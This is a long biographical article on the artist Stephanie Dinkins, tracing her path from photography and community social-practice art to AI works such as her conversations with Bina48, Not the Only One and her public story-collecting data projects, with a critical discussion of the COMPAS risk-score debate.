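# Stephanie Dinkins: a career from photography and community art to work on artificial intelligence

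## Training in photography and early community art, to 2013

Stephanie Dinkins (born 1964) is an American artist who trained as a photographer, lives in Brooklyn and has made artificial intelligence (AI) her main subject since 2014. Through films, workshops and chatbots made with communities of color, she tries to address a common complaint about AI, that a narrow group builds these systems while everyone else lives with the results. In 2023 *Time* magazine named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI and she won the LG Guggenheim Award, a prize for art that works with technology, according to *Stephanie Dinkins*, a profile from Stony Brook University, where she teaches art.

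Dinkins was about fifty when she started working with AI. She already had much of her approach, partly from a garden her grandmother kept on Staten Island and partly from an art education she began late.

### The garden in Tottenville

Dinkins was born in Perth Amboy, New Jersey, and grew up across the water in Tottenville, a small, mostly white town at the southern tip of Staten Island. Her grandparents had settled there after moving from the South. She doesn't know why they chose it, but guesses it was for work or because it was near Sandy Ground, an old community of free Black clammers. Most of the few Black families in Tottenville lived in "the flats", a small apartment complex at the edge of town. She learned much later that it was one of the few places that would rent to them.

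Her grandmother, Bernice Curry, planted the large dirt lot next to the building with grass, marigolds, petunias and other annuals, and kept it immaculate. People from the neighborhood stopped to admire it and eventually talked to her. In Conversation Project NYC's *A Conversation With Stephanie Dinkins*, an interview from 2018, Dinkins described the garden as her grandmother's way "to insert herself into the community". Dinkins has since claimed that it won over even the most hostile white neighbors, and that Black families in the area lived more safely and comfortably as a result.

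Dinkins now calls the garden social practice, which is art made from an exchange with a community, such as a workshop, a conversation or a shared garden, more than from an object. On this view, Curry's work included both the marigolds and the conversations at the edge of the lot between people who otherwise had little reason to speak to each other. A photograph of the flower beds would not show those conversations. One could object that Curry was just gardening. She never called herself an artist, and Dinkins applied the term long afterward, using vocabulary she had learned in the art world. The claim about safety also rests on Dinkins's memory, and the garden's effect on the neighbors' prejudices would be hard to establish even with more witnesses. Still, the story is good evidence of where Dinkins got her idea of what art can do, and she has told it in much the same form more than once.

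Curry made things indoors too. She had little money and built what she lacked from things she found, including a bathtub enclosure made of old screen doors. She kept doing this long after she had to. First-time visitors to the apartment got a tour in which she explained each object and how she had made it. Dinkins says she is an artist because of her grandmother. The tours seem to be part of that influence, along with the handiwork, since explaining things to visitors became a large part of what Dinkins does.

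### From publicity to photography

Dinkins's first medium was photography. She remembers being in her grammar school's darkroom in third grade, and told Conversation Project NYC that this "was the start of photography for me". She did not study art in high school or college. In college she chose marketing and advertising because they seemed like a way to earn a living and still use her imagination. Near the end of college she made friends, two of them painters, who treated museums as a central part of life, and she kept going to museums and galleries with them for years.

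Books had influenced her earlier and, by her account, more deeply. In the same interview she traced her thinking about being and about blackness to Toni Morrison, Alice Walker and Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man*, the 1952 novel about a Black narrator whom other people refuse to see. She said she would "still almost say" that she is not an art person, and that what she cares about is the idea. This is slightly surprising given her training, but it fits her work, which has often changed medium while keeping to a small set of concerns.

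Dinkins moved into art in the early 1990s. She was working as a publicist and had tired of what she saw as the false urgency of corporate life. Her mother's death, when Dinkins was quite young, had left her with a sense that one should do things now and an inheritance that let her follow her curiosity instead of a career. She quit and traveled in Central America for six months, photographing the Indigenous communities she met.

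When she got home, she exhibited the pictures on Staten Island. She has described the audience's response to them more fully than the response to any of her other work before 2014. She had meant to show resilient people, rich in tradition and love, in whom she recognized something of her own life, but visitors talked only about the poverty they saw. Dinkins acknowledged that viewers brought their own assumptions, but she also blamed the images for failing to convey her point of view. She concluded that she needed training in how to make pictures and think about them.

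There is little independent evidence for this period. The New York Public Library's *Stephanie Dinkins*, an entry in its catalog of photographers' identities, lists her as a photographer active on Staten Island in the 1990s. This agrees with her own account, but the entry does not describe her photographs.

The Central American portfolio got her into the General Studies Program of the International Center of Photography, a museum and school in New York City. She completed the program, an immersive year-long certificate course with students from many countries, in 1995. Surrounded by people who took photographs constantly, she found that she wanted to make videos, carvings and installations (works that fill or alter a space). She decided she needed a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the graduate degree for practicing artists, in which students mainly make work and defend it to teachers and classmates.

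Dinkins did not know how to choose a school and knew few people who could advise her. Whenever she noticed that she kept returning to a gallery, she read the résumé of every artist who showed there to see where they had studied, what prizes they had won and where else they exhibited, and she aimed for whatever seemed within reach. This led her to the photography program at the Maryland Institute College of Art in Baltimore. The Laundromat Project, a New York arts organization that later gave her a residency, dates her degree to 1997.

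The program's director, Will Larson, welcomed work that crossed into other media, and the students' work ranged from documentary to fine art. Most of Dinkins's classmates were Black people from several generations, and she credits them with much of how she thinks about and teaches art. She also found a model of Black leadership there in Leslie King Hammond.

After her MFA, Dinkins was unsure what to do next and, at a friend's suggestion, applied to the Independent Study Program of the Whitney Museum of American Art in New York. The Laundromat Project's biography of her lists her as an alumna but gives no year; by her own account, she attended after receiving her degree in 1997. The program teaches critical theory through seminars and heavy reading, alongside studio work. Dinkins expected to be out of place there. She distrusted rarefied talk about art and preferred intuition and craft, but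 thought she had to learn the language of the contemporary art world to function in it.

It was harder than she expected. She struggled to absorb so much theory and still make interesting work. Other people in the seminar often credited her sharpest remarks to someone else with brown skin. She also felt increasingly expected to make a particular kind of object, about Blackness and hybridity (the mixing of cultures and identities), which made her feel fetishized. She says it took her years to get back to her own ideas, but that she would do it again.

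Dinkins chose highly regarded schools partly for their reputations, because people reading her résumé look for names they know and a Black woman in the United States needs every opening she can get. She thinks this is sad and now argues against using schools as a shorthand for judging people, though it helped her. She also came away from the Whitney objecting that something is missing when an artist can't put an idea into language anyone would understand. That view later helped her explain algorithms to people who had never been asked what they thought of them.

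### Exhibitions, and another Stephanie Dinkins

Her work was on public view soon after graduate school. Her name appears in connection with *New York Times* reviews of exhibitions at four venues. Holland Cotter reviewed Taller Boricua, a Puerto Rican arts center in East Harlem, in November 1998; Helen A. Harrison reviewed the Long Island Museum in August 2003 and the Islip Art Museum in July 2004; and Benjamin Genocchio reviewed Wave Hill, a public garden in the Bronx with galleries, in April 2006. This is a respectable record for an artist without a commercial profile, and it shows her work in community and regional spaces well before she had a reputation in technology.

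The medium is clearer for one show from the same years. photography-now's *Group exhibitions of Stephanie Dinkins* lists her in "Veni Vidi Video II", at the Studio Museum in Harlem from 28 April to 4 July 2004. The title suggests video, which she had already started to move towards at the International Center of Photography. Conversation Project NYC also includes the Studio Museum in the list of venues printed with its interview. Neither source describes the piece.

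Dinkins was probably in a second video exhibition, though this is unconfirmed. In 2007 and 2008 the art museum of Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta, held "Cinema Remixed and Reloaded", a two-part survey of Black women's moving-image art since 1970. Diverse, a magazine about higher education, reported that the show had more than 40 artists and was the first to look closely at Black women who make video art. It later traveled to Houston. The evidence that Dinkins took part is that her list of venues includes both the Spelman museum and the contemporary art museum in Houston.

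The website photography-now also lists Dinkins in *The View From Here*, a show of landscape photographs by women at the New Orleans Museum of Art from July 2025 to January 2026. The photographer in the show is probably a different person with the same name. The New York Public Library lists a second Stephanie Dinkins, who lived from 1913 to 1997 and was active as a photographer in New Orleans in the 1950s. The museum's exhibition text includes Stephanie Dinkins among the "regionally significant figures", which fits the New Orleans photographer much better than a New Yorker known for AI. The text doesn't identify the photographs by title, so this isn't certain, but the show is probably not evidence that the Brooklyn artist made Southern landscapes.

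### Art in the laundromat

Dinkins has never been very comfortable with galleries as the main outlet for her work. She prefers residencies, in which an organization gives an artist time, space and company, often without requiring the artist to make anything to sell. Her first was at Art Omi in Ghent, New York, where she worked beside established artists and beginners. She says she can often trace later opportunities to people she met at residencies. The Laundromat Project also lists residencies at the Blue Mountain Center and the Santa Fe Art Institute but gives no dates.

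Dinkins's 2007 residency with the Laundromat Project was the one that most resembled her grandmother's garden. Risë Wilson, who lived in the Bedford-Stuyvesant section of Brooklyn, conceived the organization in 1999 as a way to bring art to places where people already gathered. According to The Laundromat Project's *History*, she chose laundromats because people have to do their washing whatever the state of the economy, which made the laundromat "a kind of de facto public space". The group incorporated in 2005 and placed its first three artists in working laundromats in 2006, under a program called Create Change. Dinkins joined the following year. In 2008, during the financial crisis, the board suspended the program for a year.

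According to Americas Quarterly, the organization's resident artists each developed a public project in a local laundromat over six months, and a panel chose the proposals for artistic merit and likely effect on the neighborhood. In 2006 one resident, Rudy Shepherd, parked a drawing cart outside a laundromat and invited people to stop and draw while their clothes were in the machines. In 2007, when Dinkins was also a resident, Sarah Kolker held regular workshops at the Laundry Room in Harlem and asked her young neighbors to write down how they wanted the area to look in thirty years.

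These projects are clear examples of social practice art. People who came in to wash clothes ended up drawing or thinking about the future of the block, and what they did was the artwork. The projects also show a weakness of the form, which is that it leaves little behind. Dinkins's own contribution is hard to trace for this reason. The Laundromat Project lists her as a 2007 artist-in-residence but doesn't say what she made or where.

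Dinkins may well have worked in 2007 at "the corner of Putnam and Malcolm X Boulevard" in Bedford-Stuyvesant. The biography that Conversation Project NYC printed lists the corner among museums and galleries, with no title or date. Hip-Hop Wired's *The Laundromat Project Features Artists in Laundromats Across New York* mentions a laundromat at that intersection, Marmy's, where a later resident, Aisha Cousins, showed a project called "Mapping Soulville". Because that evidence concerns a different artist in a different year, the corner may also have been the site of some other street project. The biography lists it alongside the Studio Museum and adds that Dinkins shows in such a mixture of venues "by design".

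The years just after the residency are the hardest to document. The biography published by The Laundromat Project has no dated entry between 2007 and 2018, and it presents her early career mainly as a list of institutions. Her interests are easier to trace than the works she made. In 2018, Dinkins told Conversation Project NYC that social justice, equity, and who is visible and who is not had always been part of her practice. The Central American photographs and the laundromat residency give this some support, but she was looking back from work on AI that had made those themes explicit. Knowing how strongly they ran through everything she made would require descriptions of the early videos and sculptures. In a statement for Buffalo AKG Art Museum's *Conversations with Bina48*, she identified her filmed talks with a robot, begun in 2014, as the place where she "made the turn to working with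 artificial intelligence".

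## The turn to artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2019

In 2014 Dinkins was showing a class at Stony Brook University some videos of ASIMO, Honda's walking robot, because she had heard that it could dance. YouTube suggested a video of another robot, Bina48, a bust of a Black woman on a stand. The class watched a news reporter interview it, and Dinkins kept looking through the videos afterward.

Dinkins told O'Dwyer in a 2023 interview for *Document Journal* that most of the people talking to the robot were white, and that she wondered why she couldn't talk to it too. She was not used to technology that looked like her. She told Conversation Project NYC that she had wanted to know how a Black woman becomes "a beacon for this really advanced technology in America". She also wanted to befriend the robot, and has said she can't explain exactly why.

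### Conversations with Bina48

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt commissioned Bina48 from Hanson Robotics in 2007 as a likeness of her wife, Bina Aspen Rothblatt, and the company released the robot in 2010. The couple's Terasem Movement hopes that people will one day transfer their minds to machines, and Bina48 is an early experiment toward that goal. The robot has two cameras, a microphone, and thirty-two motors under a rubber skin that produce sixty-four facial gestures, according to Christiane Paul's essay in Mitra (2024), *On Love & Data*, the catalogue of a later survey of Dinkins's work.

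Bina48 uses speech recognition software to pick out the words of a question. It then generates a reply from a database of more than a hundred hours of Bina Rothblatt's thoughts and memories, from earlier conversations and, when it is online, from internet searches, according to Art21 Magazine's *Robots, Race, and Algorithms* (2017). Dinkins saw the effect of those earlier conversations on her third or fourth visit, when the robot, which usually turned to large philosophical subjects, asked whether she knew any good gossip. Her host, Bruce, explained that townspeople had started coming to talk to it, as well as journalists and researchers.

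A residency near Bina48's home in Bristol, Vermont, led to Dinkins's first visit to the robot. She phoned to ask if she could come, and Terasem readily agreed because it wanted as many people as possible to talk to the robot. A photograph caption in A Blade of Grass' *Building Equitable AI* dates the visit to August 2014. Upstairs, Dinkins found Bina48 switched off behind a desk, and it looked to her like a dead thing. Before they could talk, Bruce had to make an imprint of her voice so that the software could understand her.

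Dinkins returned to Bina48 over several years and filmed their talks. In the videos she wears a white T-shirt and scarf like the robot's, sits face to face with it and copies its movements. She repeatedly asked it, "Who are your people?" People use this question to ask about someone's family, home town and community. Bina48's replies wandered. According to Paul, the robot described humans at different times as its family and as aliens, and called itself a humble primate while pointing out that robots keep getting smarter. Dinkins enjoyed these moments because they showed where the robot's information was inconsistent. She was also pleased when Bina48 told her that friends don't need to thank each other. Other visits went badly, and she labeled the recordings of one "bad day".

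Sources differ on how Bina48 answered when Dinkins asked, "Do you know racism?" In the transcript of the Ford Foundation's short film *Conversations with a robot*, Bina48 replies with a memory of attending a Baptist college in 1983 and 1984. The college told her to stay out of sight because wealthy donors were visiting and "they definitely don't want to see a dark face". Paul quotes a different reply, "Well, I didn't have it", after which the robot digressed. Art21 Magazine reported only that the robot changed the subject. These accounts may come from different visits or from different cuts of one long answer.

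Bina48's reply about the Baptist college is specific and painful, and it presumably comes from Bina Rothblatt's own life. The robot did have something to offer on racism, but Dinkins thought it lacked depth. She told Kameelah Janan Rasheed, in *Building Care into Data*, that Bina48 could talk about race then "on a politically correct, surface level", and that its data was not specific enough for the Black woman it appeared to be. In the Ford film she granted that the robot was largely true to its model, but called it "one representative specimen".

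The cause of the flatness is also unclear. Sarah Wolozin's introduction to an interview with Dinkins in *Community, Art, and AI* attributed many of the robot's remarks to "well-meaning white programmers", but Dinkins says in the Ford film that the programmers included a Black man. In her interview with Conversation Project NYC, Dinkins suggested that race matters less than empathy to people trying to build a digital consciousness, because the robot is supposed to have emotions. She found Bina48 more fluent about empathy. The software may also have been weak at conversation generally, since it was evasive about its gender and unsure whether it was a mammal. Asking Bina Rothblatt the same questions and comparing her answers with the robot's would help to separate these explanations.

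Dinkins drew a larger lesson from the visits, and she still held it in March 2026. In Scientific American's *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her*, she said that people with very good intentions had made something "seemingly flat", and asked what would happen when the makers didn't care about such questions at all. If one accepts her judgment of the answers, one robot is enough to show that well-meant systems *can* flatten Black experience. The talks can't show how common the problem is in other systems. Dinkins was making art, and the version that museums show consists of four short videos totaling four minutes, selected from years of visits.

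### From one robot to the courts

Dinkins lived in a mostly Black and brown neighborhood of Brooklyn, and she began to wonder whether people there knew how artificial intelligence would affect them. Unlike a robot in Vermont, some software had power over them. As an example, she cites a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, of a program that courts use to rate defendants.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined COMPAS, a Northpointe product that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. It calculates scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The questions cover topics such as a parent's time in prison and friends' drug use, but not race. The reporters obtained the scores of just over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges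 within two years.

COMPAS was right 61 percent of the time, and at roughly the same rate for Black and white defendants, but it tended to make opposite kinds of mistakes for the two groups. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts every score above "low" as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
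| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe rejected the finding of bias. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, argued that the reporters had ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending and had chosen the wrong statistics. The core of its defense is the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica replied that this measure reflected the judge's point of view. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, 805 had still received a higher-risk rating, and it did not help them that the rating was about equally reliable for white people.

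Both sides can be right about the numbers. If one group has a higher rearrest rate, and an imperfect score is equally reliable for the people it flags in each group, the two groups can't have the same rates of both kinds of error. Much of the argument is therefore about which kind of equality courts should provide. The reporters also calculated that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score after accounting for age, gender, criminal history and later rearrest, but Northpointe said they had set up that statistical model incorrectly.

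Dinkins claimed more than the report showed. She told Scientific American that judges used the software to work out how long someone would stay in jail, that it rested on data from a historically biased system, and that people were "automatically getting more time just by being Black". COMPAS predicts rearrest and does not calculate sentences. Broward County, where all the figures in the table come from, used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, not for sentencing. The company kept its calculations secret, so the reporters did not show what data had shaped the formula.

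She has a better example in a Wisconsin case that Angwin and colleagues reported. A prosecutor and defense lawyer had agreed on a year in county jail for Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. The judge saw Zilly's scores, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. After one of Northpointe's founders testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing, the judge cut the term to eighteen months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

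Judges in some places did see the scores at sentencing, and at least one lengthened a prison term because of them. Zilly first heard of his score at the hearing where it counted against him. That detail supports Dinkins's next project better than her own summary does, because the project started from the idea that people should know about such systems before they encounter one.

### The workshops at Recess

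Project al-Khwarizmi (PAK) is a series of workshops that teach communities of color what algorithms are and where algorithms affect their lives. It is named after Muhammad ibn Musa al-Khwarizmi, the medieval Persian mathematician whose name is the origin of the word "algorithm". Dinkins told Conversation Project NYC that she meant the hard-to-say name as a slight provocation. In late 2017 she ran PAK as a pop-up at Recess Assembly, an art space in downtown Brooklyn, next to a video installation of her talks with Bina48.

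In *Project al-Khwarizmi (PAK)*, Dinkins planned to bring together artists, young people and elders of color with computer and data scientists. Participants would start with algorithms they already knew. Her example is the instructions that Black parents give their adolescent children for surviving an encounter with the police. Like a program, such advice pairs a condition with an action: if an officer stops you, keep your hands where he can see them; if he asks for your license, say where it is before you reach for it. Participants would then use what they had learned to design a web-based chatbot together.

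The activities at Recess were looser than this. Dinkins's clips from the space include a story circle about AI, a dance exercise that introduced algorithms, an unplanned conversation about wages and a visitor who, in her words, "schools us about AI". Recess also hosted a free two-and-a-half-hour session with the design group Matter–Mind Studio. Thought Gallery's *Matter Mind Studio Workshop*, an events listing, invited people to consider how to express the several sides of their identities and then design their own workshop. Dinkins has said that PAK participants made chatbots with online tools and gave them voices that fitted their own cultures. She has not described a finished version of the shared chatbot in the same detail.

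Dinkins said that people arrived with ideas from popular culture, mostly about robots taking over or taking jobs. Their "ears perk up", she said, when they realized that algorithms were already affecting them. She wanted them to be able to tell whether they were dealing with a person or a program, and to ask how they might use the program to their advantage. Her account is a teacher's impression, and nobody seems to have tested what participants knew before and after. Such knowledge also has limits. A teenager can learn and adjust her parents' instructions about the police, but a defendant can't adjust a COMPAS score whose formula is a trade secret. Dinkins accepted part of this, since PAK's aims include finding ways to exploit a system's biases where people can't remove them.

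### Building Not the Only One

The workshop chatbots still ran on other people's systems. In 2018 Dinkins began Not the Only One (N'TOO), in which she tried to choose the contents of an AI herself. In the Ford Foundation film she said she wanted "to kind of counteract Bina48" with an AI that told her own family's story.

Dinkins began with interviews, and NVIDIA's *Not the Only One (chatbot) with 3D avatar* gives a total of forty hours of oral history from three women. The eldest, born in the South in 1932, moved north as a teenager and worked in one factory for forty years. The others were born in 1964 and 1997. Paul's essay and Cooper (2019), in *Inheritance*, both call the second woman the daughter of the first. This seems to be a mistake, because Dinkins herself was born in 1964 and told Rasheed that she made the work with her aunt and her niece. She had hoped to pass on something of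 her grandmother, who gardened in Tottenville, to later generations. Recording formal interviews helped, because her relatives answered questions about things they had never wanted to discuss.

Forty hours of talk is far too little to teach a neural network how English works. Developers normally train the network first on a large body of existing text, and film dialogue was a common choice for chatbots at the time. Dinkins looked for such a base and found nothing "loving enough to put my family on top of". She objected to what she calls violence in data, meaning stereotypes and labels. She pointed out that Black characters in films had often been servants or supportive friends and seldom the protagonist.

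So she assembled her own base dataset, about 40,000 lines in addition to the interviews. Cooper lists Toni Morrison's novel *Sula* and W. E. B. Du Bois's *The Souls of Black Folk* among the training texts. Both books depict painful events, which suggests that Dinkins was willing to include such events as long as Black people were at the center of the account.

Wikipedia describes N'TOO as using a "recursive" neural network, but this is almost certainly a mistake for "recurrent". NVIDIA says the work is based on the "Deep Q&A repository", and the public code known as DeepQA uses a recurrent network. This kind of network processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, which a second part uses to produce a reply word by word. A recursive network instead combines words according to a branching structure, such as a sentence's grammar.

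Visitors talk aloud to N'TOO, a dark, shell-like sculpture with the three women's faces molded into its sides. It contains a microphone, speakers, proximity sensors and a computer, and it answers in the first person as one character. Dinkins explained in *Not The Only One* that she wanted the story of a family rather than of separate individuals. The single character is an odd choice for an artist who worries about flattening, since it merges a factory worker born in 1932 with a biracial woman born in 1997, and a visitor can't always tell whose life an answer comes from.

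N'TOO's answers often don't fit the questions. Dinkins told Scientific American that the small dataset makes the piece "very wonky", and that she prefers its non sequiturs to "sitting my family's history atop historic cruelty". The original recordings are clearly a better way to preserve what her aunt said. N'TOO makes more sense as a demonstration, audible to visitors, of what is lost by refusing the usual data.

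Bina48 and N'TOO both predate today's large language models, which train on enormous amounts of text and can discuss racism fluently, so the evasions Dinkins filmed in the 2010s are not evidence of how current models talk about race. A developer could now adapt one of these models to forty hours of family interviews and get a much smoother conversation. But the model would already have learned from more text than any family could read and approve, so Dinkins's objection to the underlying model would remain.

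N'TOO also learns from what visitors say to it, which raised the question of what it should be kept from learning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had begun repeating racist abuse within sixteen hours of going online in 2016. In Felix's *More than Human?* (2019), while N'TOO was on show at the Barbican in London, Dinkins said it was designed not to "hear" vulgar words, in keeping with her family's habits. She later told Rasheed that removing disagreeable content served no bigger purpose for her, and that whatever got into N'TOO reflected the society around it. She may have changed her mind, or been distinguishing between swearing and hostile opinions. By then she also thought of the piece no longer as a legible memoir but as a fourth generation of the family, which strangers were helping to raise.

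## Work since 2020: installations and stories collected for AI

People who talked to Not the Only One added to its vocabulary whether or not they meant to. In her next works, Dinkins asked the public for material directly. She began with recorded answers to a question and captioned pictures, and by 2025 she was collecting personal stories that she hoped other people would use to train their AI systems. Much of the thinking behind these works is in a 2020 essay that is mostly not about AI.

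### Afro-now-ism

Noema Magazine published Dinkins's essay *Afro-now-ism* on 16 June 2020, in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic and three weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. In it, Dinkins described the pandemic and the protests against racism as symptoms that made existing inequities visible. Most of the essay is about what Black people can do while the institutions behind those inequities remain in place.

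Dinkins's Afro-now-ism means imagining the world as one needs it to be and acting on that picture today, instead of waiting for a promised land that "may or may not manifest in your lifetime". The name adapts Afrofuturism, a movement that uses science fiction, fantasy and history to imagine Black futures.

The argument is largely psychological. Dinkins thinks that racism uses up attention, because people who must constantly answer other people's fears have less left for building anything. She thinks racism also works through ideas that people have absorbed so thoroughly that they no longer notice they came from elsewhere. She therefore wants Black people to ask what they would like to create, as well as which injustices they are fighting. She expects the barriers to return "again and again", but thinks that someone who has acted anyway is stronger. She recommends finding out where the barriers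 are hard, where they are soft and when one can ignore them.

This is good advice for an artist but harder to apply elsewhere. Often the only way to learn whether a barrier is soft is to push on it, which is far riskier for some people than for others. The best example of the approach is probably Dinkins's grandmother, Bernice Curry, whom Dinkins credits with inspiring it. Curry could plant a garden even though she couldn't change where landlords would rent to her.

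Dinkins discusses AI mainly near the end, where she suggests that ordinary people could use it to help decide what technology should do and to have "broad and direct input into governance". She doesn't explain how they would get that input, but she tries out versions of it on a small scale in her works from 2021 onward.

### Voices in a garden, answers in a booth

Dinkins (2021) described *Secret Garden* as the culmination of a residency at Nokia Bell Labs for alumni of NEW INC, an incubator for artists at the New Museum in New York. According to Dinkins's website, it premiered on 28 January 2021 at the Sundance Film Festival and as an installation at ONX Studio in Manhattan. An essay in Mitra's catalogue dates the Sundance debut to 2022, but Sundance Institute (2021) lists the work in the 2021 festival.

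Visitors to the online version wander through a field of tall flowers under a canopy of cotton and meet six Black women from different generations. One is on a slave ship, and another is growing up on a Black-owned farm in the 1920s. The others are a woman from Tottenville, a woman with a story about 9/11, a professor and an AI. Six actors played them for volumetric capture, which records a performer from many sides so viewers can move around the figure.

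Each voice grows louder as the visitor approaches. Shari Frilot, a Sundance programmer who wrote about the piece for Mitra's catalogue, noticed that after a while the voices change bodies, so that the tired farmer tells the professor's story and the enslaved woman speaks as the AI. The visitor's route determines the combinations, so each person hears a slightly different history.

Frilot built her essay on the idea that "our stories are algorithms", which Dinkins also holds. The comparison is loose, since an algorithm is a set of steps that leads to a result, and a family story rarely tells anyone exactly what to do. It works better for machine learning, where a program derives its rules from the examples in its training data, so changing enough of the stories changes the rules. MIT Open Documentary Lab's *How Black Storytellers Are Using XR and Afro-Futurism to Explore Ancestral Identity*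 quotes Dinkins putting it more modestly: "I'm thinking of story, and story as guidance."

The public contributed videos to #SayItAloud (2021). Its guide is Professor Commander Justice, a woman in a curly white wig who explains Afro-now-ism. The gallery version uses a depth-sensing camera so that she can respond to people in front of her. Visitors record their videos behind a curtain, in a booth with a screen, a record button and the question "What do you need to release to move forward?" The videos then float around the professor in small pods, and anyone can watch them online.

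Mitra, who curated the exhibition, saw wonder and a sense of community among people watching one another's answers. The critic Priya Gandhi tried the booth on a Sunday in May 2022 and told the camera that she needed to stop doubting herself. The screen showed her own face, and speaking to the camera made her clench up. In *Stephanie Dinkins: On Love and Data* (Whitehot Magazine, 2022), she wondered whether such screens would ever "feel human enough". The two accounts may both be right, because Mitra was describing people who watched and Gandhi was describing how it felt to record. The later projects depend on people being willing to share something about themselves, as Gandhi did.

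### On Love & Data

Both works were in On Love & Data, the first survey of Dinkins's art. Mitra organized it for the Stamps Gallery at the University of Michigan, where it ran from 27 August to 23 October 2021, according to the university's announcement. It then traveled to the Queens Museum in New York, where it ran from 13 March to 14 August 2022. Queens Museum (2022) gave these dates before the opening, and the Brooklyn Rail's April 2022 review, *Stephanie Dinkins*, has the same ones. One photo caption in the catalogue misdates the New York showing to 2023, though the catalogue gives 2022 elsewhere.

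In Queens, Dinkins set *Secret Garden* beside the Panorama, a scale model of New York City made for the 1964 World's Fair, so that larger-than-life women looked out over the miniature boroughs. The voices overlapped so much that Gandhi caught words such as "slavery" and "rebellion" but hardly a full sentence, which is a weakness in a work about listening to Black women.

A series of three prints and three videos showed what Dinkins thought was wrong with existing data. She made it by asking an image generator for a smiling Black woman, using several different wordings. The program was a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The Brooklyn Rail compared one result to a tree stump with two mouths and no eyes, and described the other two as misassembled, blurred and swollen faces. The pictures illustrate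 her point vividly but don't prove it, because image generators of that period mangled faces of many kinds and the series has no white women for comparison.

Her proposed remedy was an app, Binary Calculations Are Inadequate to Assess Us, which visitors could use in voting booths. It prompted them to donate an image of abundance, flourishing or generosity and describe it in detail. They chose its color from a menu that ran from marshmallow through almond and chestnut to obsidian, and gave it a date between 1700 and 2070, so they could date a picture of the world they wanted in the future. The last question was what they would need to make their life exactly as they imagined it.

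Dinkins calls the result a people's data commons. It is an example of community data, which a community gathers about itself, in its own words and for its own purposes. Mitra wrote that people could use the two collections, one of images and one of text, as an alternative to existing datasets, but gave no figures for their size and no example of anyone training a system on them. In The Rockefeller Foundation's *Stephanie Dinkins on AI Artistic Expression and Making Criticism Count*, from August 2023, Dinkins recalled that during a 2022 residency at the foundation's Bellagio Center she was still working out how to format photographs and stories as useful data.

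Meta's arts program was the lead sponsor of the Queens showing, and people could download the app from Apple's and Google's stores. Dinkins was offering an alternative to data that a few large companies control, but she relied on those companies to fund and distribute the work.

### The yellow container in Brooklyn

In 2025 Dinkins took her story collecting outdoors with If We Don't, Who Will?, a bright yellow shipping container on the plaza at 300 Ashland Place in downtown Brooklyn. More Art, a New York nonprofit that commissions public art made with communities, commissioned the work, which opened on 25 June. More Art's July press release gave 28 September as the closing date, but the organization later extended the run to 2 November (More Art, *If We Don’t, Who Will?*). The architects LOT-EK turned the used container into a small AI laboratory, and DOTDOT Studio developed the technology.

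Passersby on the sidewalk saw windows with changing faces and dreamlike scenes, day and night. Stony Brook University's *If We Don't, Who Will?* (2025) describes how people could go inside, sit down with an artist and talk about AI and identity. They could also contribute a story in writing, by voice or in conversation through The Stories We Tell Our Machines, an app Dinkins created to collect the stories. The app ran on smartphones and offered languages including English, Spanish, French Creole, Swahili, Tagalog and Amharic. ChatGPT produced the first translations, and native speakers helped improve them. Dinkins thought that offering a language imperfectly was better than leaving it out.

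An AI system then generated an image from the story and showed it on the container's outer screens. Stony Brook identifies the system only as a customized version of an open-source image-generation model. Dinkins ran it through ComfyUI, a free program in which users arrange the steps of image generation as connected boxes and can change any step. She chose ComfyUI partly because anyone can get it, and she wanted people to see that such systems "aren't mysterious". Image-generation models of this kind usually start from random visual noise and gradually remove it, guided by a text description. Neither Stony Brook nor More Art explains how a long personal story became such a description, or what Dinkins changed in the model.

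Dinkins said that unless she worked hard on the prompt and adjusted the model, "almost anything I put in gives me a white person back". She layered descriptions, such as "a woman who is black, brown, peach", and consulted cosmetics databases to learn how people talk about skin tones. She encouraged visitors to describe themselves as they wanted others to see them.

For N'TOO, Dinkins had refused to put her family's stories on top of data she found hostile. In Brooklyn she instead accepted a model with the usual defaults and worked against them. This let a stranger see a result on the spot, which would have been difficult with a system built from scratch. But a good picture on the container was not evidence that an AI had learned anything, because a prompt affects one image without changing the model. Changing what the model produces for everyone else requires training it.

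Neither Stony Brook nor More Art reports how many people took part. The number matters by More Art's own standard, since at a public discussion of the project Micaela Martegani of More Art urged the audience to contribute, saying that more stories would make the work more representative.

Dinkins planned the container as the first chapter of a series that shares the app's name. A companion work, Data Trust, opened in fall 2025 at the Institute of Contemporary Art San José. For it, she worked with scientists and community members to collect stories from Black and brown communities in the Bay Area and encode them in DNA. DNA has four chemical letters, so a simple code can store any digital text by matching each letter to a pair of binary digits. Stony Brook says that bacteria hold the stories and grow alongside okra and California black oak trees. The decoded text comes back as fragments of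 math, memory and philosophy that Dinkins calls "a weird poem". She finds the errors beautiful.

### What happens to a contributed story

In *FAQs and Glossary*, Dinkins (2025) told contributors that their stories would help train experimental AI models and would not be used commercially. She promised to anonymize and randomize each story before it entered the system, and advised people to share only what they felt good about making public. The stories would belong to a data commons "created by and for the public". She did not say what rights contributors would keep or whether they could later have their stories deleted. Unless the app's terms cover this, contributors had no stated way to withdraw their consent.

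Deleting a story would be difficult in any case. One person's contribution may be impossible to find once the names are gone and the stories are shuffled, and removing it from a model already trained on it is even harder. Anonymity also conflicts with Dinkins's request for specific, unpolished accounts of how people live, because the more specific a story is, the more easily a neighbor could recognize who told it.

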